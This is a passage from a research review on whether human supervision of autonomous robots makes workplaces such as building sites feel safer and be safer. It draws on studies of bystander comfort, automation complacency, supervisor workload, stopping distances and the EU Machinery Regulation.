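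Short experiments can't distinguish these possibilities, and Fallahi and colleagues call for longer ones partly because people in a laboratory may cooperate out of obligation. The Finnish survey lasted long enough but didn't ask about autonomy. A better test would follow one crew for several months, first with a supervised robot and then with the same robot running on its own, and would record every fault. It would also need a second crew that used the two versions in the opposite order, to separate the effects of autonomy and familiarity.

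#### Harmless mistakes and serious ones

The danger of the task is a more convincing explanation for why the preference reverses, though researchers have hardly tested it. In all of the reversals, people had little reason to fear the robot. Misplacing a toy block wastes a few seconds, but a robot that misjudges a corner while carrying plasterboard could break someone's leg.

The best comparison within a single study comes from Yang and colleagues, whose participants mostly wanted to steer the robot themselves for the riskier household tasks but not for the harmless ones. The risk was harm from a mistake in the task rather than from the robot hitting somebody. The meta-analysis in which trust fell when robots did essential tasks unsupervised is consistent with this.

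Experts have behaved similarly with real robots. Gombolay and colleagues cite an account of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the US military's research agency, in which robots carried out tasks in a mock disaster. Most often, a supervisor approved a few actions at a time, close to level 5 of ten, and teams went back to manual control when the autonomy failed. These teams knew their robots well, so unfamiliarity can't explain their caution. They may have been responding to the unreliability of robots at the time as much as to the consequences of a mistake.

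But people can want control even when there is no danger. The tiles in the Dutch experiment were harmless, and people still found the work easier when they led. Researchers could test the effect of danger directly in virtual reality by having the same robot carry either foam panels or steel beams past a worker, with and without a supervisor. If the preference for supervision were much stronger with the beams, danger would explain much of the conflict.

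#### Saved effort and lost control

van Dijk and colleagues explain their disagreement with the earlier experiments by what people got in return for giving up control. Gombolay's participants avoided minutes of planning, and those who built a bridge with an autonomous robot finished sooner. The Dutch participants gained nothing, because every board took 90 seconds whoever led. This explanation fits the real-robot experiments in the table best. It also helps to explain why autonomy was less popular for balancing blocks than for sorting them.

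Savings in time or work don't fully explain which robots people prefer. Gombolay's participants also saved time when a human did the planning, yet this hardly changed their opinion of that colleague. In the pen-fetching experiment, the robot did the same work in every version, but people still differed in how much they liked it and how secure they felt. Some of the conflict between findings therefore comes from what researchers measure. For the same task, the same people may rate the autonomous robot higher on affinity and the supervised one higher on security.

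Saved effort also matters only to the people whose effort is saved. Someone who has spent all morning steering the plasterboard robot may be glad when it starts to drive itself, especially if its first few trips go well. The electrician on the stepladder never had to steer it, so autonomy saves them no work, and their only concern is whether the robot will stop.

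## What makes a robot feel safe to people who do not control it?

Bystanders tend to feel safer when a robot passes at a distance or works behind a barrier, and when they can predict where it will go. Seeing a person in control of it may also reassure them, but most of the evidence for this comes from small experiments on university campuses. Most studies of autonomy recruit people who operate the robot, instruct it or share its task, so researchers know less about bystanders than about any of these groups.

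### Factory workers and a large vehicle

The most relevant study, *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs* (Howey, Schreiter and colleagues, 2026), put ten factory workers in front of a full-size automated guided vehicle (AGV). AGVs move goods around factories and warehouses without a driver. The participants assembled trucks or drove forklifts at STILL, a forklift manufacturer in Hamburg, and four had considerable experience with AGVs. Most AGVs can carry between one and eight tonnes, so they are far more dangerous than the small service robots used in most research.

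Each participant stood still while the vehicle approached in a straight line at up to 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. It slowed to 0.8 metres per second, flashed an amber light, swerved around the participant and returned to its original line. The three routes it took left different amounts of room between it and the participant. Participants experienced this both in reality and in a virtual copy.

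They also held a controller with a pressure-sensitive trigger, which they squeezed harder the more threatened they felt. The trigger records brief moments of alarm as they happen, which a questionnaire after the run can miss. Howey and colleagues converted the pressure to a number from 0 to 1 and added it up over the distance the vehicle travelled. A full squeeze while the vehicle moved two metres would score 2.

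| Route | Setting | Runs in which people squeezed the trigger | Average threat score | Average time squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | Real | 75% | 2.0 | 3.8 s |
| | Virtual | 90% | 3.5 | 6.4 s |
| Medium | Real | 50% | 0.7 | 1.1 s |
| | Virtual | 40% | 0.6 | 1.8 s |
| Wide | Real | 20% | 0.7 | 0.9 s |
| | Virtual | 30% | 0.9 | 2.4 s |

Most of the benefit came from avoiding the close route. On the real routes, the average threat score fell by about two-thirds from the close route to the medium one. It was no lower on the wide route, though fewer people squeezed the trigger at all there. Participants also tended to rate the real wide route as safer than necessary.

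Participants then designed their own routes for the vehicle in virtual reality. They tended to combine the medium route's sideways gap with the wide route's early turn, and overall they preferred the vehicle to pass at 1.5 to 2 metres. The distances for the three set routes were measured from the person to the vehicle's centre, so the free space between them was smaller. The early turn could be useful in a corridor because it makes people more comfortable without needing extra width.

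People felt slightly less safe in virtual reality, rating their safety 0.7 points lower on a five-point scale. The vehicle seemed closer and faster there. Three participants felt less safe even though they knew nothing could hit them. Experiments in virtual reality may therefore exaggerate how threatening a robot is, particularly when it passes close by.

These figures are rough because the study had only ten participants, and their threat scores varied widely. The participants worked for a forklift manufacturer, so they may have been unusually relaxed around large vehicles. None of them was walking, carrying anything or concentrating on a job, and they all knew the vehicle was coming. The electrician on the stepladder might want the robot to stay more than two metres away, or might not notice it until it was closer than that.

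### Speed and stopping distance

A suitable distance also depends on speed, because a faster robot needs more room to stop. Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, combine the two in a safety index for a person whom a robot is approaching:

index = ((d − v²/2a − 0.46) / (3.7 − 0.46))^ρ

Here d is the distance to the robot in metres, v is the speed at which the gap is closing, and a is how hard the robot can brake, so v²/2a is its stopping distance. The other two distances come from research on personal space, where 0.46 metres is the edge of a person's intimate zone and 3.7 metres is where public space begins. The index ranges from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), and the exponent ρ adjusts it for how cautious a person is.

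Suppose a robot that can brake at 1 metre per second squared is two metres away, and ρ is 1. At 1.6 metres per second, it needs 1.28 metres to stop and the index is 0.08. At 0.8 metres per second, it needs 0.32 metres and the index is 0.38. Halving the speed cuts the stopping distance by three-quarters, which is a good reason for a robot to slow down before it reaches people.

Pandey and colleagues estimated ρ for 30 bystanders, mostly students, who stood beside the route of a robot in a mock medical evacuation. The average was 0.97, but the most cautious person's value was 2.87, which would give the slower approach in the example a score of only 0.06. So one member of a crew could find the robot much too close at a distance that suits most of the others.

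Bystanders who found the robot more predictable tended to score higher on the fitted index, with a correlation of 0.49. Their average safety rating barely changed with brief experience, from 4.29 out of 5 on the first run at each setting to 4.30 on the second, though ratings that high had little room to rise.

The robot drove itself in some runs and an operator steered it in others, but comparing these runs doesn't show whether supervision reassures bystanders. The participants didn't know when someone was steering, and the robot's speed also differed between the two types of control.

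### Close work and barriers

Construction researchers have mostly studied people who work next to a robot, which differs slightly from having one drive past. Chang and Hasanzadeh (2024), in *Toward a Framework for Trust Building between Humans and Robots*, found only seven studies of trust between workers and robots in construction. Most tested a single factor, and most relied on self-reports.

One of the seven, *Enhancing Perceived Safety in Human–Robot Collaborative Construction Using Immersive Virtual Environments* (You, Kim and colleagues, 2018), compared people who worked alongside a virtual robot in a shared area with people whose area was separate from the robot's. A barrier divided the two areas, according to the University of Michigan's *Virtual reality job trials for collaborative robots*. People felt safer when the areas were separate, and those who felt safer were more willing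 to work with the robot in future.

You and colleagues attribute this to greater trust in the robot and a stronger feeling of being on the same team. A barrier may help people feel like teammates because someone who doesn't have to watch a robot's arm can pay more attention to the shared job. The role of trust and team feeling is less certain than the effect of the barrier itself, because the researchers controlled the barrier but only measured the other two. People who felt safe for some other reason might also have reported more trust and team feeling.

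A barrier works regardless of the robot's level of automation, and it may cost less than a supervisor. It suits a bricklaying robot that stays in one place much better than a plasterboard robot that has to share a corridor with people. A contractor could instead run the plasterboard robot when people are away, for instance by scheduling deliveries during breaks.

*Analyzing Trust Dynamics in Human–Robot Collaboration through Psychophysiological Responses* (2024) reports a later experiment in virtual bricklaying that varied the robot's speed, proximity and angle of approach, the type of workspace, and how closely the person and robot interacted. Workspace and level of interaction affected trust most. The effects of speed, proximity and angle depended on these two, so a speed or distance that feels safe in one workspace may not feel safe in another.

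The experiment also found a significant positive correlation between proximity and trust. Read literally, this means people trusted the robot more when it was closer, which seems to contradict both the barrier experiment and the German vehicle study. But some researchers record proximity as a distance in metres, and if these researchers did, the correlation would mean people trusted the robot more when it was farther away.

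If closeness did raise trust, the difference in tasks could explain the conflict. Someone building a wall with a robot needs it nearby, while someone walking past a vehicle gains nothing from being close to it. A bricklayer may also trust a robot to place bricks accurately and still flinch when its arm swings past. Distance rules for bystanders should therefore come from studies of bystanders, even though fewer of those exist.

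### The same robot with and without a handler

An operator may drive a robot differently from the way it drives itself, so a fair test of visible supervision has to keep the robot's motion the same whether or not people see an operator. A few experiments have done this, but none studied workers on the job.

In the most detailed study, *Look to my Lead*, Chonkar, Hemkumar and colleagues recruited 26 people on the University of Texas at Austin campus. Each walked along a hallway towards Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. The robot always ran the same program, which moved it to the opposite side of the hallway when the person was 8.5 metres away. It walked alone in one version. In the others, a researcher walked beside it, followed it while pretending to steer with a game controller, or held it by a harness or a leash.

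Participants' safety ratings after each pass did not differ significantly between the five versions. When participants ranked the versions against each other at the end, they placed the remote-controlled, harnessed and leashed robots as the safest, but not the robot with a researcher simply walking beside it. People may therefore care more about whether somebody has a visible means of controlling a robot than about whether somebody accompanies it. However, the hallway was only 1.8 metres wide, and a person walking beside the robot left less room to pass than a person walking behind it, which may also have affected the ranking.

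The rankings are weak evidence that a handler makes much difference. By the end, participants had seen all five versions and could probably guess what the researchers were comparing. A ranking also shows which version people consider safest, but not how much safer they consider it. With the pen-fetching robot, too, people ranked the remote-controlled version higher for security only when they compared the versions at the end.

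In *What's That Robot Doing Here?*, Hauser, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran a revised version of the earlier study with 22 people and again found few significant differences in the questionnaires. In interviews, though, participants reacted positively to having another person there. Chan and Hauser (2023) analysed interviews with 21 students who had met the robot when it was either alone or on a leash held by a researcher. Students said that a human's presence made them more confident that the robot was safe.

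Hauser and colleagues think the questionnaires asked the wrong questions. They suggest that passers-by mainly want to know what a robot is doing there, whereas standard questionnaires ask about its characteristics. This is plausible, but the samples were also too small to detect a modest effect reliably. The setting may have hidden part of the effect, because participants in a university experiment, unlike workers on a building site, can presumably assume that researchers are monitoring the robot even when it walks alone.

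A handler's presence can also discourage people from interacting with a robot. In the master's thesis *Do People Change their Behavior*, Sun (2018) recorded how 459 passers-by responded to a robot offering sweets in a university library. About 25% interacted with the robot when it was alone, compared with 13% who interacted with the robot, its handler or both when the handler stood next to it. More people came in groups when the handler was absent, and groups were more willing to approach, but people on their own also interacted more when the handler was absent (19% compared with 10%).

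Sun measured whether people approached the robot, not whether they felt safe, and people may have avoided the handler because they felt watched or didn't want a conversation. The handler in the library said little to passers-by, which may have seemed unfriendly. Some people asked whether the handler was controlling the robot, so standing next to a robot isn't enough to show who is in charge of it.

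### Replacing a supervisor in the corridor

Suppose the plasterboard robot comes round the corner towards the electrician's stepladder with a supervisor walking behind it. The electrician sees that somebody is watching the robot. As it gets closer, the electrician can raise a hand or call out, and the supervisor can pause the robot until the electrician has climbed down. If the robot doesn't slow down, the supervisor can stop it, provided they react in time.

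The electrician will probably find this more reassuring if the supervisor is a trusted colleague, as the household study by Yang and colleagues suggests. A supervisor in the site office is much less reassuring, because the electrician has nobody in sight to signal to.

A machine could provide some of these cues without a person. A sign or screen on the robot could show the electrician its task and destination. The cue that somebody is watching is harder to replace. A lamp could indicate that a remote supervisor is connected, but it would stay lit even if that supervisor had stopped paying attention.

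A robot may show where it is about to go more clearly by slowing down and turning early than by flashing a light. Howey and colleagues cite earlier tests in which people seemed to rely mainly on a vehicle's movement to predict its path and to ignore its lights and sounds. Their own vehicle's amber light was part of the manoeuvre they tested, so their results can't show whether the light itself helped.

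Where the layout allows them, predictable paths are probably the best substitute for a supervisor. Older guided vehicles follow fixed routes that people who see them every day can learn. Vehicles that plan their own way around obstacles are harder to predict, so more autonomy can make a robot less comfortable to be near, even if it never hits anyone. A contractor could reduce this problem by keeping the plasterboard robot in a marked lane wherever possible and letting it leave only at low speed.

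The electrician also needs a way to get the robot's attention. Cameras could detect a raised hand, and the robot could stop and flash to confirm it. *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025) describes a robot in a public place that signalled when it was uncertain, so that passers-by could help. The passers-by seemed to feel empowered by having some control over it. One participant thought trust improved because the robot still needed humans. On a building site, though, a robot that kept asking for help would make bystanders like the electrician supervise it when they have their own work to do.

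Reliable automatic stopping would make the supervisor less necessary, but bystanders can't tell that a robot will stop until they have seen it do so. Many of the students Chan and Hauser interviewed relaxed once they realised the robot would avoid them. Before the robot starts making deliveries, a contractor could therefore show each new crew how it stops for a person.

A stop button within reach comes closest to giving the electrician the supervisor's power over the robot. A button on the robot is little use to someone on a stepladder, who would have to climb down and walk over to press it. A wireless button worn on a belt would be better, though accidental presses could repeatedly halt deliveries.

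None of these experiments gave bystanders a way to stop the robot. In the German study, squeezing the trigger only recorded how threatened people felt and had no effect on the vehicle. Researchers could repeat the study and, in half of the runs, add a button that stops the vehicle. If people felt less threatened in those runs even when they never pressed it, a stop button would be worth providing for reassurance as well as for emergencies.

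## Does human supervision make a site safer?

A supervisor can make a site safer if a problem develops slowly and the robot doesn't detect it. Supervisors are much less effective at preventing sudden collisions, because people react more slowly than sensors and find it hard to keep watching a machine that rarely fails. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that counted missed faults or measured how well people took over from the robot, rather than from injury records.

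### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Engineers often automate a process because a computer can control it better than a person can, then ask a person to check that the computer is doing it properly. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that people do this checking badly. The paper is about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where operators watch for faults and take over when one occurs.

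Watching an automated system is hard because so little happens. Bainbridge concluded from earlier studies of vigilance that even a highly motivated person can't watch a nearly unchanging display effectively for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect rare faults, and somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

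Taking over is hard because skills fade without practice. An experienced operator who has only watched for months may control the process as clumsily as a beginner, just when a fault has made it unusually difficult to control. They also lack up-to-date knowledge of the process. In manually controlled plants, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who takes over from a robot in an emergency doesn't have time to do this.

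Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot kept correcting for the fault, so the pilot didn't notice it until the autopilot could no longer compensate and the aircraft fell thousands of feet. A plasterboard robot with a worn track could similarly steer slightly to one side to stay straight. Its supervisor would see it driving normally until it could no longer correct the drift.

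A contractor may not notice these problems at first, because the first supervisors may have steered the robot by hand for months and can rely on that experience. Their successors may never have steered it. Bainbridge suggests giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because real faults are too rare to learn from.

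Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the operators switched to manual control on night shifts unless managers were present. The operators evidently preferred to control the plant themselves, and doing so kept them in practice.

*Ironies of Automation* argues from examples and earlier studies, not a new experiment, and its half-hour limit applies to displays on which very little happens. A supervisor walking behind a robot on a busy site has much more to look at than one watching a screen. But later researchers have reached similar conclusions. In *From Here to Autonomy*, Endsley (2017) describes a conundrum in which more autonomous and reliable systems leave their overseers less aware of what is happening and less able to take over. In *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration*, Hopko, Wang and Mehta (2022) reviewed 61 studies of people who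 share a workspace with robots. They report that people tend to supervise a robot less as they come to trust it, and that someone who loses track of where the robot is is more likely to collide with it. The typical study in that review had only about 20 participants, many of them young.

### Taking over after a failure

People who no longer control a process directly, whom researchers call "out of the loop", tend to lose situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. The 1995 experiment on this problem gave participants a navigation task that a computer program could do for them. When the program failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. People who had kept more control over the program lost less awareness, probably because they were still working out decisions themselves instead of just checking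 the program's.

Kaber and Endsley tested ten levels of automation on 30 university students, who had to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen. In some trials, the automation failed three times and left the students in manual control for a minute. In others, the screen froze while the researchers asked the students what was happening in the task.

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found that the students dealt with the most boxes when the computer helped only to carry out their choices. They dealt with fewer when it also helped them to think of strategies, and they let the most boxes reach the centre when they did everything by hand. But people recovered less well from a failure if the automation had been carrying out the task for them, so the kind of help that most improved routine work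 also made failures harder to deal with.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. Their main evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which three of them and another colleague published in 2014. They ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated how closely this ranking matched a ranking of the results. A correlation of +1 would mean that a measure always rose with automation, and −1 that it always fell.

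| Measure | Experiments with data | Average correlation with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

The trade-off was steepest when automation went from helping people understand a situation to helping them choose what to do. In the experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. This figure seems to come from only two experiments, since the others didn't measure how well people took over, so it is weak support for a sharp boundary. It does fit the general idea that people who choose actions themselves stay better prepared to take over. If so, letting workers set the plasterboard robot's route, as some want to do, could also make them better supervisors.

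These experiments compared more and less automated systems, all with a person who could take over, so they don't show that a robot would be just as safe unsupervised. A supervisor who takes over slowly may still prevent an accident that an unsupervised robot would cause. The risk is that a contractor counts on the supervisor to perform as well as someone who has been steering all morning.

### Do trained crews have the same problem?

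Most of the participants in these experiments were students doing unfamiliar tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone else, and those four show little sign of the trade-off. This is a serious objection, but the four experiments are a poor test of it because only one, with air traffic controllers, seems to have measured performance after the automation failed. That experiment found no effect of automation on that measure or any other.

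Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the idea on professionals in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed nuclear power plant crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator. Their situation awareness rose with automation instead of falling, and the predicted harm to their performance after failures didn't appear.

Wickens and colleagues replied that a valve in the plant had failed, not the automation. The automation guided the crews through a procedure and kept working throughout, and a good guidance system should help a crew deal with a faulty valve. They also objected that the awareness test measured whether crews knew which readings were important, rather than what the readings were. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, and the crews' own ratings did suggest that more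 automation left them further out of the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning answered these criticisms in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and remained sceptical that the lumberjack effect applies to complex work.

The objection about the valve seems right, and it matters on a building site. If a hoist breaks down and the plasterboard robot alerts its supervisor that it can't deliver, the automation is working and makes the supervisor's job easier. If the robot mistakes an open lift shaft for a clear floor, the automation has failed, and the supervisor has to notice without its help. The nuclear experiment suggests that trained crews can benefit from automation when other equipment fails, but it doesn't show how they would do when the automation itself fails.

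Research on partly automated cars hasn't settled this question either. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings as mixed. For example, some researchers found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

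### Checking a robot's work

Some supervisors check a robot's output rather than its movements. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether people put less effort into this checking when a robot has checked first. They asked 42 students to look for defects, such as scratches and soldering faults, in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Each picture was blurred except for a small square that the student moved with a mouse, so the researchers could record where each student looked and for how long.

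One group worked alone. The other received pictures of boards that a robot arm called Panda had supposedly inspected already, with red marks around the defects. The inspection was staged, and the researchers had decided in advance which defects Panda would mark. It marked all 72 defects in the first three quarters of the experiment, then missed 5 of the 24 in the last quarter.

Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, and students working after the robot found 3.30. Yet both groups searched about 90% of each picture, took about the same time, and said they had tried hard. The researchers suggest that those who worked after the robot kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it revealed.

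The result is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.029 suggests, because that value seems to come from a one-sided test, which can only detect a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07. Also, by the last quarter, the students working alone had found defects throughout, while those working after Panda had seen no unmarked defect in 240 pictures. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes a well-known tendency for people to miss things they rarely find, as when airport staff screen bags for knives. The students who followed Panda may therefore have missed defects because they no longer expected any, rather than because they left the work to the robot.

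Even when people checked less attentively, the robot and the person together did better than either alone. The table adds the further defects that people marked to the robot's 91 correct marks out of 96, assuming that nobody removed a correct mark.

| Who checked the boards? | Share of defects found |
|---|---|
| A person alone | About 80% |
| The robot alone | 94.8% |
| The robot, then a person | 98.2% |
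| The robot, then a person as attentive as those working alone | 99.2% |

The human check caught about two-thirds of the defects the robot missed. But inspectors were less attentive after the robot than when they worked alone, so 1.7 defects got through on average instead of 0.8. A factory that expected the same care in both cases would underestimate its remaining defects by about half.

One remedy is to hide the first inspector's results from the second. Cymek tested this with pairs of people who searched images for rare targets, one after the other. When the second person couldn't see the first person's marks, neither searched less than people working alone. When the marks were visible, the second person searched for less time than the first, though each pair still found more targets than one person did. A factory could hide the robot's marks until the inspector has finished, but this would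 take longer, and the marks could no longer guide the inspector to likely defects.

Adding a second supervisor is a less reliable remedy when both watch at the same time. Cymek cites an experiment with a simulated chemical plant in which two people cross-checked the automation's decisions. Each checked so many fewer decisions than a person working alone that together they did not check significantly more. Two people watching the same screens in a site office could easily each assume the other is paying attention.

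### How many robots can one person supervise?

A supervisor is cheaper if one person can look after several robots. The maximum depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to deal with it. While one robot works alone, the supervisor can deal with others:

maximum number of robots = neglect time / interaction time + 1

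If each robot works alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, the supervisor can help nine others before the first needs attention again, so one supervisor can handle at most 9 / 1 + 1 = 10 robots. If each needs 3 minutes of help, the maximum falls to 9 / 3 + 1 = 4.

A supervisor can reach this maximum only if each robot needs help just as the supervisor finishes with the last one. Real robots may need help at the same moment, for instance when a delivery blocks the corridor they all use, and then all but one must wait. The supervisor can't make up the lost time later, because the maximum leaves no spare minutes. The table shows the average wait in a standard queueing model, where robots ask for help at random times and the time each request takes varies randomly around an average.

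| Neglect time | Interaction time | Number of robots | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 min | 1 min | 10 | 2.0 min |
| 9 min | 1 min | 5 | 0.5 min |
| 9 min | 3 min | 4 | 3.1 min |
| 9 min | 3 min | 2 | 0.8 min |

With ten robots, an average of about two and a half are out of action at any time, either waiting for help or receiving it. Halving the number of robots cuts the average wait by about three-quarters. A shared cause, such as the blocked corridor, would make waits longer than the model predicts because the calls would no longer be independent.

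Whether waiting is dangerous depends on what the robot does in the meantime. A robot at level 5 of the ten levels waits for approval. At level 6, if the supervisor has 30 seconds to veto each plan but is often busy with another robot for longer than that, many plans will go ahead unreviewed.

Interaction time should also include the time a supervisor needs to work out what a robot is doing. If this adds 30 seconds to each minute of help, the maximum falls from ten robots to seven (9 / 1.5 + 1). A contractor who times only the help, perhaps in a demonstration with a single robot, will assign too many robots to each supervisor.

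The formula counts only robots that detect that they need help. Supervision is not good protection against a rare fault that triggers no alarm, whether the supervisor watches ten robots or one. A supervisor of ten at least stays busy and in practice, and Bainbridge observed that operators who deal with frequent alarms gain plenty of experience. But if one of the ten drives towards a hole that its sensors have missed, the chance that the supervisor is watching it is at most about one in ten. A supervisor with only one reliable robot to watch would be free to notice the hole, but might be too bored to do so.

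### Stopping in time

Even an attentive supervisor may be too slow to prevent a collision. Suppose the plasterboard robot is moving at 1.6 metres per second when someone steps out of a doorway in front of it. The robot keeps moving at full speed until its brakes come on, and then needs another 1.28 metres to stop, as in the earlier safety-index example.

Assume an onboard sensor takes 0.1 seconds to detect the person and apply the brakes. A supervisor in the site office takes 1.5 seconds to notice the person and press the stop button, and sending the camera picture and the stop command over the network adds a total of 0.5 seconds. A supervisor who is looking at another robot takes four seconds longer.

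| What stops the robot? | Delay before braking | Distance to stop at 1.6 m/s | Distance to stop at 0.8 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard sensor | 0.1 s | 1.4 m | 0.4 m |
| Attentive supervisor | 2 s | 4.5 m | 1.9 m |
| Supervisor looking at another robot | 6 s | 10.9 m | 5.1 m |

If the person steps out three metres ahead of the robot, the sensor stops it with more than a metre and a half to spare. The attentive supervisor reacts too late, because the robot travels 3.2 metres before the brakes come on. Slowing the robot to 0.8 metres per second would give the attentive supervisor enough time, but not the distracted one.

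The delay matters more for heavier and faster machines. A driverless mining truck travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers 28 metres during a two-second delay, before it starts to brake. A better network would help only slightly, because most of the delay in this example comes from the person.

Bainbridge similarly concluded that if a failure in an industrial plant develops within a few seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process. By the same reasoning, a contractor shouldn't use a remote supervisor to make up for a poor collision sensor. The robot should also stop by itself when it loses its connection, because a stop command can't reach it.

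A sensor that scans at ankle height may miss a board sticking out from a trestle at head height, and it can't detect that the crew in the next room is about to carry a bath into the corridor. A supervisor who learns of the bath a minute in advance has plenty of time to hold the robot back. Supervision is therefore most useful for changing the robot's plans before it gets close to anyone, while the sensor reacts when someone steps out of a doorway.

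A supervisor walking behind the robot avoids the network delay and may see things that a camera misses. But if the supervisor also takes 1.5 seconds to react, the robot would still take 3.7 metres to stop. A visible supervisor may reassure the electrician on the stepladder more than a sensor does, even though the sensor is better at preventing this kind of collision.

### What injury records can show

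None of these experiments or calculations counts injuries on real sites. Injury records from mines with driverless trucks would be especially useful, because the trucks are dangerous and work long hours. But such a mine could report far fewer injuries just because its trucks no longer carry drivers, even if they were no safer for people nearby.

Heinold, Funk and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *OSH related risks and opportunities for industrial human-robot interaction* that robots can reduce physical harm by taking people out of dangerous places, but can also introduce new risks such as collisions. They drew on five reviews covering 492 studies and on the expectations of 27 workers at three European manufacturers. Both sources dealt mostly with psychological and social effects, so they help little in estimating injury rates.

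The following invented figures show how to separate the effect of removing people from the effect of better machines. Suppose a mine replaces 100 truck drivers with 10 remote supervisors and reduces the number of people working near the trucks from 40 to 30.

| | With drivers | Driverless |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries to drivers in a year | 6 | 0 |
| Injuries to people near the trucks in a year | 4 | 3 |
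| All injuries | 10 | 3 |
| Injuries per 100 workers | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| Injuries per 100 people near the trucks | 10 | 10 |

Injuries fall by 70% entirely because people were removed, and each person near the trucks faces the same risk as before. The injury rate per 100 workers rises slightly, because most of the workers who left were drivers, who were injured less often than people near the trucks.

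If the driverless mine instead had only one injury, there would be nine fewer than before. Removing people would explain seven of the nine, and the trucks, the traffic rules or the supervisors may have prevented the other two. With numbers this small, a difference of two could also be chance, so a fair comparison would need several years of records or several mines.

To learn what the supervisors contributed, the mine would need to record near misses as well as injuries, and to note for each one whether the truck stopped itself, a remote supervisor stopped it, or somebody nearby pressed a button. Accident reports alone would understate what supervisors contribute, because they include the hazards supervisors missed but not the ones they dealt with. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, argues more generally that engineers treat variation in human performance as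 a fault to control, when it is an asset that most safety measures depend on. For example, a supervisor who sends a truck the long way round because a road looks soft after rain may prevent an accident, but the injury figures won't show it.

Removing people from danger is also harder on a building site. A mine can keep most people off its haul roads, but the plasterboard robot has to use the same corridors as the electrician. The robot spares labourers some heavy carrying, which may protect their backs, but it adds a moving machine to everyone else's workplace. To know whether the site had become safer, a contractor would need to count both injuries from carrying and injuries caused by the robot.

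Warehouse records need similar care, because robots can reduce one kind of injury and increase another. Heinold and colleagues note that robots can spare workers repetitive movements that damage muscles and joints, but warn that work can become faster and more intense when managers design it around the robot's speed. When robots bring shelves to a picker, the picker walks less but may reach and lift more often in an hour. Someone who watches the robots for collisions can't reduce the strain on the picker's shoulders unless they also have the authority to slow the robots down.

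## Where do laws and labour agreements require a person in charge?

European law will soon require a supervisor for many autonomous mobile machines. California requires an operator at the controls of moving farm equipment, and the contract for dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts bans equipment that runs with no human involvement. These rules resemble what many workers say they want. The European and Californian rules are meant to keep people safe, while the port contract is mainly meant to protect jobs. Few of the rules require anyone to watch a machine continuously, and several would allow a highly autonomous robot as long as somebody could stop it.

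### The EU's supervisor

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), sets safety requirements for most powered machines sold in the EU. It will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational safety rules in Europe. The regulation mainly binds manufacturers, but member countries may add their own rules to protect workers who use the machines.

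A mobile machine counts as autonomous if it can perform all its essential safety functions in its working area without an operator's permanent involvement. The plasterboard robot would probably qualify even if a supervisor approved each route, because occasional approval isn't permanent involvement. "Where relevant", such a machine must have a supervisory function, which lets a supervisor receive information and give limited orders from a distance. The regulation sets five main conditions:

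- The supervisor must have a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement, and of whether it is safely positioned.
- The machine must alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention.
- The supervisor may use the function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state.
- These commands may work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are operational.
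- The machine must not be able to operate while the supervisory function is inactive.

The regulation defines the supervisory function as "remote non permanent surveillance", so a supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time and could do other work until an alert arrives. These provisions set no limit on how many machines one person may supervise. Alerts reduce the need for constant watching, but they can't warn of a hazard that the machine has missed.

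The regulation requires the machine's control system to perform the safety functions by itself, even when carrying out a supervisor's order, so preventing collisions doesn't depend on the supervisor. The machine must also work in a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, or detect nearby people and obstacles, or both if the risk assessment calls for it. A contractor can hardly enclose a corridor that several crews use, so the plasterboard robot would need to detect people.

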